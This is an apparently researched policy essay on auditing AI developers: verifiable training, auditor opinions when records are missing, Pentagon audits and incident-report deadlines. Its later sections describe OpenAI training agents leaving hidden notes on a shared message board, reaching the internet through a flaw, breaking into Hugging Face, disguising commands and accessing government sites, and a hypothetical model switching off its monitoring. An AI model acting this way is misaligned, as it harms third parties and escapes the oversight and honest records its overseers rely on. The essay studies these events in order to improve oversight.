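Some researchers use the protected environment only to check training that takes place outside it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed such a system for fine-tuning, in which a cloud company trains an existing model further on a client's data. The company trains the model on ordinary chips and sends the client hashes of intermediate results. The client later picks a small block, such as four layers of the model over three training steps, and the protected environment recalculates it. The client never sees the weights, and the environment doesn't have to hold the whole model. Jin and colleagues report that this added little to training time on several open models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly for training that protects personal data, with a secure processor rechecking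 a random part of what a faster, untrusted chip calculated.

### What a law could require by a fixed date

Frontier developers could lodge hashes now. They already save logs and checkpoints, and the hashes take up almost no space. Donaghy and colleagues hashed their model in about six seconds, so hashing it once an hour would take less than 0.2 per cent of the running time. A frontier model is far larger, but many more machines can share the work.

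| Method | What it can establish | Measured cost | Largest model tried | Could a law require it at frontier scale now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lodging roots | A record has not changed since lodging | About 6 seconds to hash the model in *OPEN-1B* | 1.61 billion weights | Yes |
| Rerunning segments (Jia and colleagues) | One checkpoint leads to the next, within a tolerance | The share of training repeated, plus storage | About 23 million | The records for it, yes; a pass mark, no |
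| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | The model trained on most of the stated data | 1.3% of training compute, plus reruns | 1 billion | Only as a trial, and only for pre-training |
| Repeating the whole run (Srivastava and colleagues) | The stated training gives exactly these weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor | 117 million | No |
| Exactly repeatable training (Donaghy and colleagues) | Any chosen step is correct | About 5 times slower, before hashing | 1.61 billion | No |
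| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | The whole calculation is correct | 15 to 22 minutes a step | About 10 million | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed weights achieve this score | 131 seconds for the main operations | 13 billion | No |

A law that relies on rerunning segments would have to say how large a difference counts as a failure. Regulators have little basis for choosing that number, because the model in the experiments by Jia and colleagues was about 20,000 times smaller than the example frontier model. Regulators could still require developers to record seeds and data order and to keep randomly drawn checkpoints, so that auditors can use them once a sound tolerance exists. After a trial, a law could probably also require signed hardware reports on tests of a finished model, provided that the model fits in one protected system.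 Signed reports on a complete frontier training run are not ready, because the protection would have to cover the whole cluster.

A developer can't add these safeguards to a training run afterwards. If it hashes a broken log in December, the hash shows only that the log has not changed since December. An auditor can't rerun a segment without the checkpoint at its start, and repeating the earlier training would produce a different checkpoint. The trainer has to calculate the seed before training and log the rounding choices during it, and a secure chip can sign only for a program that it runs. A zero-knowledge proof of training needs the original data, starting weights and data order. Liang and colleagues' method works later on any surviving checkpoint, but it tests only what that checkpoint can do.

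A legal deadline for capturing this evidence would therefore have to depend on when the training takes place. For a run that starts on 21 January 2028, the developer would need working hashing software and a recipient for the first root by that day, regardless of when it hires its auditor.

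## What an auditor concludes when records are missing

If a developer has deleted a log and kept no copy, its auditor must decide what to conclude without it. Accounting has detailed rules for this, because auditors often examine businesses that have lost ledgers, skipped a stock count or withheld a file. Auditors in many countries follow the international standard *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, and auditors of US public companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. The two standards match on most points.

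### From a missing record to an opinion

The auditor first looks for other evidence. Under ISA 705, being unable to carry out a particular test is not a scope limitation if another test provides enough evidence. For example, an auditor who missed a warehouse's December stock count could count the stock in February and work backwards through the delivery notes. If this provides enough evidence, the audit report doesn't have to mention the missed count, according to the PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation").

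If nothing can replace the record, the auditor has to find out why it is missing. The cause may be outside the company's control, such as a fire that destroyed its books. It may be the timing of the audit, as when the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the stock count. An auditor of AI training records hired in December would also be too late to examine measurements that software deleted in March. If managers have blocked access, the auditor must ask them to stop and, if they refuse, tell the board. The auditor may also have to reconsider the risk of fraud.

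Next, the auditor judges how much the gap matters by asking whether the errors it could hide would be material, and whether they would be pervasive. An error is material if it could change what a reader decides. It is pervasive if its effects spread beyond particular items, or if the items affected make up a substantial part of the whole.

| What the auditor has found | Effects are material but limited | Effects are material and pervasive |
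|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence to show an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to rule out an error | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A clean opinion means the auditor had enough evidence and found no material error. A qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a stated matter, and an adverse opinion rejects them. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

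The wording matters because readers may skip the details. The PCAOB considers "subject to" too weak for a qualified opinion and wants the word "except" or "exception". The exception must also refer to the possible errors. An auditor may write "except for the possible effects of the missing invoices", but not "except for the limits on our work", because the second phrase doesn't identify what could be wrong with the accounts. In a disclaimer, the auditor doesn't list the tests it performed, since a long list could distract readers from the lack of an opinion.

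An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't approve individual items in the same report, but can sometimes treat separate statements or years differently. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor approves a company's balance sheets for two years but gives no opinion on the first year's income, because nobody from the audit firm saw the opening stock count. An AI auditor might similarly reach a conclusion about the safeguards in place at the end of the year but not about how they worked in the spring.

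When managers block access and the possible effects are pervasive, ISA 705 requires the auditor to resign if that is practical and lawful, and otherwise to disclaim an opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished can issue the disclaimer, explain the obstruction in it and then resign.

A disclaimer of opinion is a finding about the records. It neither clears the company nor means that it did anything wrong. An auditor with proof of serious and widespread errors must issue an adverse opinion, and the PCAOB does not let the auditor disclaim instead. An auditor that disclaims an opinion because some records are missing must still report any error it knows of elsewhere. Otherwise, a lenient auditor could use a lost file to avoid reporting a violation it had already found.

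Under these rules, routine deletion doesn't excuse missing evidence. The PCAOB discusses such deletion in connection with uncertain matters, such as an unsettled lawsuit. If evidence about the matter once existed but the auditor couldn't get it because of the company's retention policy, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is appropriate. The auditor can't sign a clean opinion even if the deletion was legal.

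### Three missing months of transcripts

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will review every alert from its reinforcement learning monitor within two days. The auditor asks for the 2028 transcripts, with the alerts and review times stored alongside them, but all the records from July to September are missing. In the other nine months the monitor raised 900 alerts, and staff reviewed all but two on time. Before starting, the auditor had decided that reviewing 95 per cent of alerts on time would count as substantial compliance.

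If the missing months were like the others, they contained about 300 alerts, making 1,200 for the year. Staff reviewed between 898 (about 75 per cent) and 1,198 (99.8 per cent) of those on time, depending on how many of the missing 300 they reviewed on time. The developer could have passed or failed, so the gap is material. If it had lost only ten days of records, or about 33 alerts, its lowest possible result would be 97 per cent, and it would pass regardless of what the lost records contained.

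The estimate of 300 alerts may be wrong, because a misbehaving model could have set off thousands in August. The auditor therefore needs a count from another source, such as the service that pages engineers.

**The auditor can rebuild the records.** A backup might survive, or a contractor that runs the training environments might have copies. An engineer's memo recalling an uneventful summer would not be enough. The auditor would compare the number of copied attempts with the training software's count, and check the copies against the job records and any hashes that an outsider received at the time. If everything agrees, and the copies show that staff reviewed the alerts on time, the auditor can give a clean opinion. The auditor doesn't need every record, since proof of 242 timely reviews out of the missing 300 would bring the total to 95 per cent.

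If the auditor can't rebuild the missing transcripts, the opinion depends on how many of the auditor's conclusions relied on them. A qualified opinion is appropriate if, for example, the framework contains twenty promises and the auditor can check nineteen of them from minutes, test results and job records. It might read, "Except for the possible effects of the missing transcripts, the developer substantially complied." If the audit covers only the monitoring of reinforcement learning, a quarter of the main evidence is missing for nearly every conclusion, which points to a disclaimer of opinion. ISA 705 gives no percentage for a "substantial proportion", so two competent auditors could disagree about cases between these two.

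**The loss covers a known incident.** Suppose the incident log records that a model switched off part of its monitoring on 14 August. The missing transcripts would cover what may be the most important event of the year, and the auditor can't tell whether the model did this once or hundreds of times. That uncertainty affects the developer's promise about alerts and its statements about its safeguards and its response to the incident, so the auditor would probably issue a disclaimer. But if surviving emails show that staff ignored an alert for a week, the auditor has proof that the developer broke its promise and must report the breach.

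The auditor also has to find out when the transcripts were deleted and who deleted them. If software erased them on its usual schedule before anyone noticed the incident, the loss may be innocent. If an engineer erased them on 20 August, six days after the entry in the log, the auditor would have to ask who ordered it. If managers did, the auditor would treat the loss as obstruction, tell the board and doubt other assurances from the same people. If the framework included a commitment to preserve evidence after an incident, the deletion itself broke that commitment, which the auditor can prove without seeing the transcripts.

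| Situation | Likely opinion |
|---|---|
| The auditor finds reliable copies showing timely reviews | Clean |
| No copies, but the gap affects only one promise among many | Qualified |
| No copies, and most conclusions depend on the transcripts | Disclaimer |
| No copies, and the gap covers a known incident | Disclaimer, along with any breach that other evidence proves |
| Other evidence proves serious and widespread breaches | Adverse |
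| Managers had the transcripts deleted to keep them from the auditor | Disclaimer or withdrawal |

### What the AI audit rules allow an auditor to say

An Illinois auditor would have no explicit permission to issue a disclaimer, which is a statement that the auditor could not determine whether the developer complied. In the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, the report must include "a description of whether" the developer has substantially complied, and a developer could argue that this requires a yes or a no. But the Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the United States usually means the accounting profession's own rules, and those rules allow disclaimers. An auditor can reasonably conclude that a disclaimer is allowed under the Act, although no court has decided the point.

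The Attorney General might also argue that an audit that ended without a conclusion doesn't count, which would expose the developer to a penalty. The developer could reply that it hired a qualified auditor and handed over everything it still had. If the auditor resigned, the developer's position would be weaker, since it would have no report at all. The Act doesn't require an auditor who resigns to tell the state why.

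The required description of "the nature of the information reviewed" gives readers some protection, but an auditor could satisfy it with very little detail. In the example, "We reviewed reinforcement learning transcripts" would be true. "We reviewed transcripts for nine months of 2028, and those for July to September no longer exist" is far more useful, but the Act doesn't clearly require an auditor to be that specific. The developer could also try to redact the more specific statement on security grounds.

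The developer writes its own "high-level summary" of the findings, which many people will read instead of the report. If the developer summarised a qualified opinion as "independent auditors confirmed our compliance", it could break the Act's ban on materially misleading statements about its framework. A developer that made the statement reasonably and in good faith would have a defence, but that defence would be hard to rely on if the auditor's exception appeared on the first page of the report.

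The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has stricter wording for its licensed outside assessors, called IVOs. Each IVO report would have to describe any material limits on scope, access or information, and anything else that kept the IVO from a thorough assessment. A senior member of the IVO would have to certify that the report omits no material information. The IVO's licence would also be at stake, so an IVO that found three months of transcripts missing would have several reasons to report the gap.

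The bill has no such clause for its annual compliance audit, though logs are just as likely to be missing there. An auditor could still describe the gap voluntarily, and the bill's reference to generally accepted auditing methods would support that. But a developer that objected could point out that Congress had required the disclosure in one part of the law and not in another, and courts often treat such differences as deliberate. Congress could fix this by copying the IVO clause into the section on compliance audits and adding that an auditor may decline to reach a conclusion. Illinois could make the same change.

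### Who bears the cost of a missing record

If the state sues a developer for breaking its own framework, the state normally has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred. If the transcripts that would settle the question no longer exist, the case may fail, so missing records help the developer that lost them unless another rule applies.

US courts can reverse that advantage, but only in some circumstances. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to save electronic records that it should have kept for an expected lawsuit, and the lost records cannot be replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost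 them, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to keep the evidence from its opponent.

A developer whose software deletes chip measurements after fifteen days would rarely face such a sanction, because at that point it usually has no reason to expect a lawsuit. But once it has reported a critical safety incident to the state, it would struggle to claim that it did not expect an investigation. The Illinois Attorney General would probably sue in a state court, where judges have their own powers to punish the loss of evidence and can be less demanding about intent. Deliberate destruction can also be a crime. After Arthur Andersen staff shredded documents about Enron, Congress made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

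These sanctions depend on somebody bringing a case. A legislature could go further and treat any required record that an auditor can't verify as a failed test. The argument for this is that the developer decides what to keep and can usually keep it cheaply. If only proven breaches are penalized, a developer that suspects a breach gains by letting the log expire. Counting a missing log as a failure too would remove that incentive. US tax law works roughly this way, since a taxpayer who claims a business expense generally has to prove it and may lose the deduction without a receipt, even if the expense was real.

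The objection to such a rule is that it punishes developers whose records are missing for legitimate reasons. Disks fail, and privacy law may require a company to delete personal data. A developer that lost three months of transcripts in a fire would receive the same result as one that erased them to hide an incident. The rule could also lead developers to keep far more sensitive material than an auditor needs, or tempt staff to forge replacements for lost records. An auditor might hesitate to report a small gap if doing so automatically led to an adverse finding against the client.

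Tax law offers a compromise between accepting an undocumented claim and rejecting it entirely. In 1930 a federal appeals court heard the case of George M. Cohan, a Broadway star who had spent heavily on travel and entertaining but kept no accounts. The tax authorities had allowed him no deduction for these expenses. The court told them to estimate the amount, and said they could choose a low figure because the uncertainty was Cohan's fault. Congress later required proper records for travel and entertainment deductions.

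In the transcript example, a regulator could similarly assume that the missing months were worse than the other nine. If it assumed that one in ten of the 300 alerts from those months was late, the developer would still pass, with about 97 per cent on time for the year. The developer would fail only if the regulator assumed that more than 58 were late, or about one in five. A law could use such an estimate for accidental losses that the developer reported promptly. When the missing records cover a known incident, it could instead presume a failure, which the developer could rebut with other evidence. Such a rule would be fair only if the law had already named the records that developers must keep, which Illinois has not done.

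### Nine years of audits at the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense has undergone mandatory yearly audits since fiscal 2018, despite its poor records. These audits cover money and property rather than AI, but they show what can happen when an auditor disclaims an opinion year after year.

A 1994 law required the Department of Defense to produce audited accounts from fiscal year 1996 (the US government's fiscal year ends in September). Its records were too poor for a full audit, and in 2009 Congress gave it until September 2017 to get ready. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the government, describes the first full audit, for fiscal 2018. The auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion for the department as a whole and 2,595 notices of problems. They also reported 20 material weaknesses,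 which are control flaws serious enough to let a material error go unnoticed.

Every later audit of the whole department has also ended in a disclaimer. GAO (2025) attributed the seventh, for fiscal 2024, to ineffective systems and processes that left the department unable to support its figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) dates the eighth's release to 18 December 2025. According to the Department of War Office of Inspector General, that audit covered about $4.6 trillion in assets and drew on audits of nearly 30 parts of the department. The inspector general released the ninth disclaimer on 16 November 2026.

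A disclaimer doesn't show that anyone stole or wasted money, as The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon fails its financial audit for sixth straight year* explains, although news reports often call disclaimers failures. The auditors have also found definite errors. Noury (2025), in *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*, describes a worldwide pool of F-35 spare parts that the department left out of its accounts. The department couldn't provide reliable data on which parts existed, whether its list was complete or what the parts were worth. As the accounting rules require, the auditors reported the omission as a material misstatement even though they disclaimed an opinion on the accounts that year.

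Individual parts of the department have done better than the whole. In fiscal 2018, six of 24 separately audited bodies received clean opinions. In fiscal 2025, 11 of 28 did, but another 11, which held at least 43 per cent of the department's assets, received disclaimers. Chief financial officer Jules Hurst said 14 of 25 bodies, with 56 per cent of assets, received clean opinions in fiscal 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense, counts only 12 so far and says the department expects to reach 56 per cent of assets once four more opinions arrive by February 2027. Hurst's figures may therefore include opinions that auditors have not yet signed.

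The number of material weaknesses is a poor measure of progress. It rose from 20 in fiscal 2018 to 28 in fiscal 2024 and then fell to 26. Khan explains that the department resolved only one of the two weaknesses that left the count and merged the other into a broader category.

#### The Marine Corps

In December 2013 the Defense Department's inspector general gave a clean opinion on the Marine Corps's budget schedule for fiscal 2012, a limited account of one year's funding and spending. The inspector general withdrew the opinion in March 2015, after readers had been able to rely on it for 15 months. Some Marine Corps transactions might have been in suspense accounts, where the government temporarily puts payments that it hasn't matched to the right body. Auditors who checked only the entries in the Marine Corps's own records could not have found transactions missing from those records. GAO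 separately concluded that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion.

The Marine Corps later tried again with a two-year audit, which ended in a clean opinion on its full accounts for fiscal 2023. The result was still pending when the department announced its sixth disclaimer in November 2023, and it arrived the following February. The auditors had used the extra time to visit bases and count equipment and ammunition, which gave them evidence that the accounting systems couldn't provide. They still found serious weaknesses in the Marine Corps's controls. According to Khan, the Marine Corps has received a clean opinion every year since.

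The withdrawn opinion on the Marine Corps and the later one show why an auditor may need more than a year when it has to replace poor records with physical checks. If the 2023 auditors had been required to sign in November, they might have had to disclaim an opinion on accounts they could approve three months later. The two opinions don't prove that longer audits are better, since the Marine Corps also changed its main accounting system in 2021.

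#### A deadline for a clean opinion

In its defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress ordered the Department of War to obtain a clean audit opinion by 31 December 2028. According to the Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026), the Secretary of War considers anything less unacceptable. The Illinois Act requires an audit but not a favourable result.

Because of the target, the department has shifted its work away from repairing the controls that are supposed to keep its figures accurate. Under a plan it announced in early 2026, it will concentrate on the largest figures in the accounts and have staff test big samples of the supporting evidence by hand, with help from AI tools. Khan warns that the department will not prioritize repairing key controls for at least two years. It could therefore obtain a clean opinion while its everyday figures remain unreliable, and would have to repeat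 the same expensive effort the following year.

Hurst told Reuters that passing the audit is "ultimately a time problem", because AI lets auditors test more data. The department has about 149 financial systems, some running 50-year-old code, and it drew the data for the latest audit from 61 core systems through a newer platform. Faster testing will help where evidence exists but is slow to find, though not where nobody kept a receipt.

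The department also plans to replace its 25 separate audit opinions with eight. This should reduce duplicated work, but it could make some problems less visible. A $1 billion gap is plainly material to a body with $10 billion in assets, but it may not be material in a combined account of $500 billion. So a rise in the share of clean opinions after the merger would be weak evidence that the records had improved.

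#### What the audits achieved and cost

GAO thinks the audits have been worthwhile despite the disclaimers. Khan reports that they have saved money, improved systems and given the department a better view of its property and inventory. The Army, for instance, closed 23 of 24 findings about one group of environmental clean-up costs in fiscal 2025. Khan also reports that GAO's fiscal 2012 audit of the tax service led to automatic updates of taxpayers' dates of death. By October 2024 the service had locked about 57 million dead taxpayers' accounts, which stops criminals from using them to claim refunds. These examples show that an audit can lead to improvements whatever opinion the auditor gives, although some might have happened without it.

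The department spent $187 million on the 2023 audit, which involved about 1,600 auditors and 700 site visits, according to The Spokesman-Review. That was about 22 cents for every $1,000 of its budget. Repairing its systems costs more, and Khan expects the current push for a clean opinion to take a great deal of labour and money. If staff spend two years collecting evidence for the auditors, they will also have less time to repair the systems that should produce it. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that even a clean opinion would not rule out fraud or error, because auditors examine only a sample of transactions.

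Repeated disclaimers have not stopped the department's funding. For fiscal 2027 the President requested $1.5 trillion, 44 per cent more than the year before. A disclaimer might hurt an AI developer more, since customers and investors could go elsewhere. But an Illinois developer hires its own auditor every year, so after a disclaimer it could look for one that would accept less evidence. The department cannot do this, because by law its inspector general is responsible for its audit, even when outside firms do the work.

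## Incident reports and investigations under short deadlines

A developer with only days to report an incident usually has to write the report before it has collected its logs, let alone checked them, whereas an annual auditor can spend months looking for a missing log. Lawmakers therefore have to weigh the risk that an early report may be wrong against the risk that a later one may come too late to act on.

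### When the clocks start

The Illinois Act gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The other rules set different deadlines and count them from different events.

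| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief, as in Illinois |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident |
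| EU Code of Practice: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice: a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice: serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of hours allowed. Under the Illinois wording, a court can ask what the developer's staff knew and what a reasonable person would have concluded from it. If the clock starts only when the company "determines" that something happened, managers can delay the report by postponing the meeting where they would decide. The European clock can start even later, because a developer may know of an attack for days before it learns that its own model was responsible.

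The Illinois General Assembly asks that the report give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more afterwards "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. An account that was honest on the third day could therefore remain the state's only one long after the developer learned it was wrong. The public won't see these reports, which are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency's first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2029.

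The EU Code's timetable allows for corrections to the initial report. After that report, a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Preliminary and final reports in other fields

Aviation has used staged reports for decades. Under the international rules, the country investigating an accident produces a preliminary report within 30 days, which sets out facts and normally does not state a cause. The country aims to publish the final report within 12 months. If it needs longer, it issues a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

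On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary report on 6 February. By then, its investigators had worked out from marks on the panel that four bolts were missing, and they had a photograph from Boeing's factory showing the panel reinstalled without them. The final report, which traced the missing bolts to failures in Boeing's training and oversight, took until June 2025.

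Records were missing there too. Boeing could find no document showing who had opened the panel, and the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the audio from the flight. The investigators could still examine the panel itself. People investigating an AI incident rarely have comparable physical evidence, because the logs are often the only trace of what a model did.

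Early counts of how many people or accounts a data breach affected have often been too low. The credit-reporting company Equifax said in September 2017 that a breach had affected 143 million Americans, and by the following March the figure was about 148 million. Yahoo raised its count from one billion accounts to three billion. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, said in early November 2023 that 134 customers were affected. By the end of the month it had found that the intruder had taken contact details for all users of its main customer support system. These are famous cases, not a representative sample. Short legal deadlines also can't explain all of them, since Yahoo's first figure came more than three years after the theft.

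US public companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material. They must also amend the filing when they obtain required information that was missing at first. A Microsoft case shows why the duty to amend is useful. In September 2023, the company explained how Chinese hackers had probably obtained a key that let them read US officials' email, and said it no longer had the logs to prove it. In November, it told a federal review board that the explanation was inaccurate. It didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Illinois would not require an AI developer in the same position to correct its report to the state.

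### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to say when a developer "knew". According to the chronology OpenAI published in August, agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

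On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the case. They saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, saved its storage and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

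Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the intrusion to the agents only on 20 July, after a new alert on its network. Its staff found login credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

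If a 72-hour clock had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report. If it had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in. An official who read it might have asked why the tests had resumed, though there is no evidence that a state agency could have acted in three days. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident-response leaders did not see the significance of the message board at the time. In court, the two sides would argue over whether facts known to on-call staff count as facts known to the company. The main evidence would be any incident log from those nights.

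### What METR's team was given

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything METR's three investigators read came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. According to METR and Redwood Research's summary, the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the planned repairs. It also left out what happened between 13 and 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that episode probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express.

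The evidence grew with each of the three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of relevant activity that the transcripts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Not measured |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Slightly over 90% |

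The percentages come from tracing posts on the message board to the agents that wrote them. During the second visit, METR took 15 messages about the attack and found only three of their authors in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. During the third visit, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author. This later test drew from all messages from that week, while the earlier one covered only those about the attack.

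OpenAI had picked the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It found most of the last set with a simple search for any agent that had used the board, a method METR could understand and check. On 3 August METR had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It supplied the larger set after its own test confirmed how much was missing.

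The evidence still had weaknesses. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them, and it checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, partly because the containers, the isolated software environments in which the agents worked, were reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

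The extra visits added detail and also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, also had records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside server and matched them with its own logs. Because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's logs, they are a better check on OpenAI's account than a second set of OpenAI transcripts would be.

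### AI systems as readers

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days because many were millions of tokens long, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, where it accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents.

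The AI readers made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous", and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

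The reliability of METR's findings therefore depends on how the team reached them. Team members could read a disguised command for themselves, and they tested the coverage figure on a sample. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack came from an AI search of all the transcripts, so it could be too high or too low. Findings that something did not happen, such as the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, are the least certain, because a search that misses deception produces the same result as one of transcripts that contain none. An early search for deception had already missed the disguised commands. A later search found 96 transcripts with disguised commands but missed at least one known case, and METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher.

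METR also couldn't rule out that its AI readers had lied to protect other agents, although it saw no sign of this. A future auditor could reduce these problems by using a model from a different company. It could also plant known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the reader finds. Both steps take time. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had without AI help, so a shorter deadline would make auditors rely more on AI readers and leave less time to test them.

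### What each deadline would have caught

The case has an unusually clear record of what investigators knew on which day. The table applies several deadlines to the case. The 30-day audits are hypothetical, since no current law sets a 30-day audit deadline.

| Deadline | Date | Available by then | Still unknown or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after OpenAI made the connection | 23 July | The dates, the victim and the involvement of OpenAI's models | How the agents had organised themselves and why they attacked |
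| 15 days after the connection | 4 August | METR's first draft, based on about 285 transcripts | How complete the transcripts were |
| 30 days after the attack ended | 12 August | METR's second draft | Most of the agents' activity; the disguised commands |
| 30 days after the connection | 19 August | METR's expanded draft, with over 90% of the activity | Incidents outside the period under investigation |

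A few sentences could have met every Illinois requirement for a 72-hour report. Such a report would have been useful to other companies that hosted code or data the agents might want, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether OpenAI's controls worked. OpenAI also had to add to its first public account. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post from August, the company later reported that agents had used four accounts on outside services and stated that Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. The post treats such changes as normal if the company dates and announces them.

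The data available to a 30-day audit would have depended heavily on which day the clock started. If the 30 days had run from the end of the attack, the auditor would have had to sign with data on about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. Counting from OpenAI's discovery would have moved the deadline back a week and raised that share to more than 90 per cent. The auditor would still have had to write very quickly, because METR received the fuller data only four days before that later deadline. METR published on 26 August, after OpenAI had made its final redactions.

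### What came out later

On 4 September Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, which they were using as another message board. Two outside researchers found the activity in late August, though it dated from May. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround to a backup page.

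In the next, more serious case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to non-public files on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, and reported it on 10 September, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. Any 72-hour deadline that started in August would have passed by 3 September. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

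On 25 September OpenAI disclosed more incidents from its review of past activity. Agents had used login credentials they found online to collect public data from the US Census Bureau, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission to another site. In at least 53 cases an agent had moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an outside service, according to Deschide.md's *Boţii OpenAI au intervenit neautorizat pe site-urile mai multor agenţii guvernamentale*, which relays a BBC report. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but the company accepted that this was not an appropriate use.

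Outsiders were still finding activity that OpenAI had not announced. Transluce, a research lab that tests AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found suspicious activity on other government sites that it couldn't clearly attribute to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company, concluded that some of the activity cannot be reconstructed from public records. Researchers can see only the traces that agents happened to leave on the open web, so they would need OpenAI's logs to find out which model acted and on what instructions.

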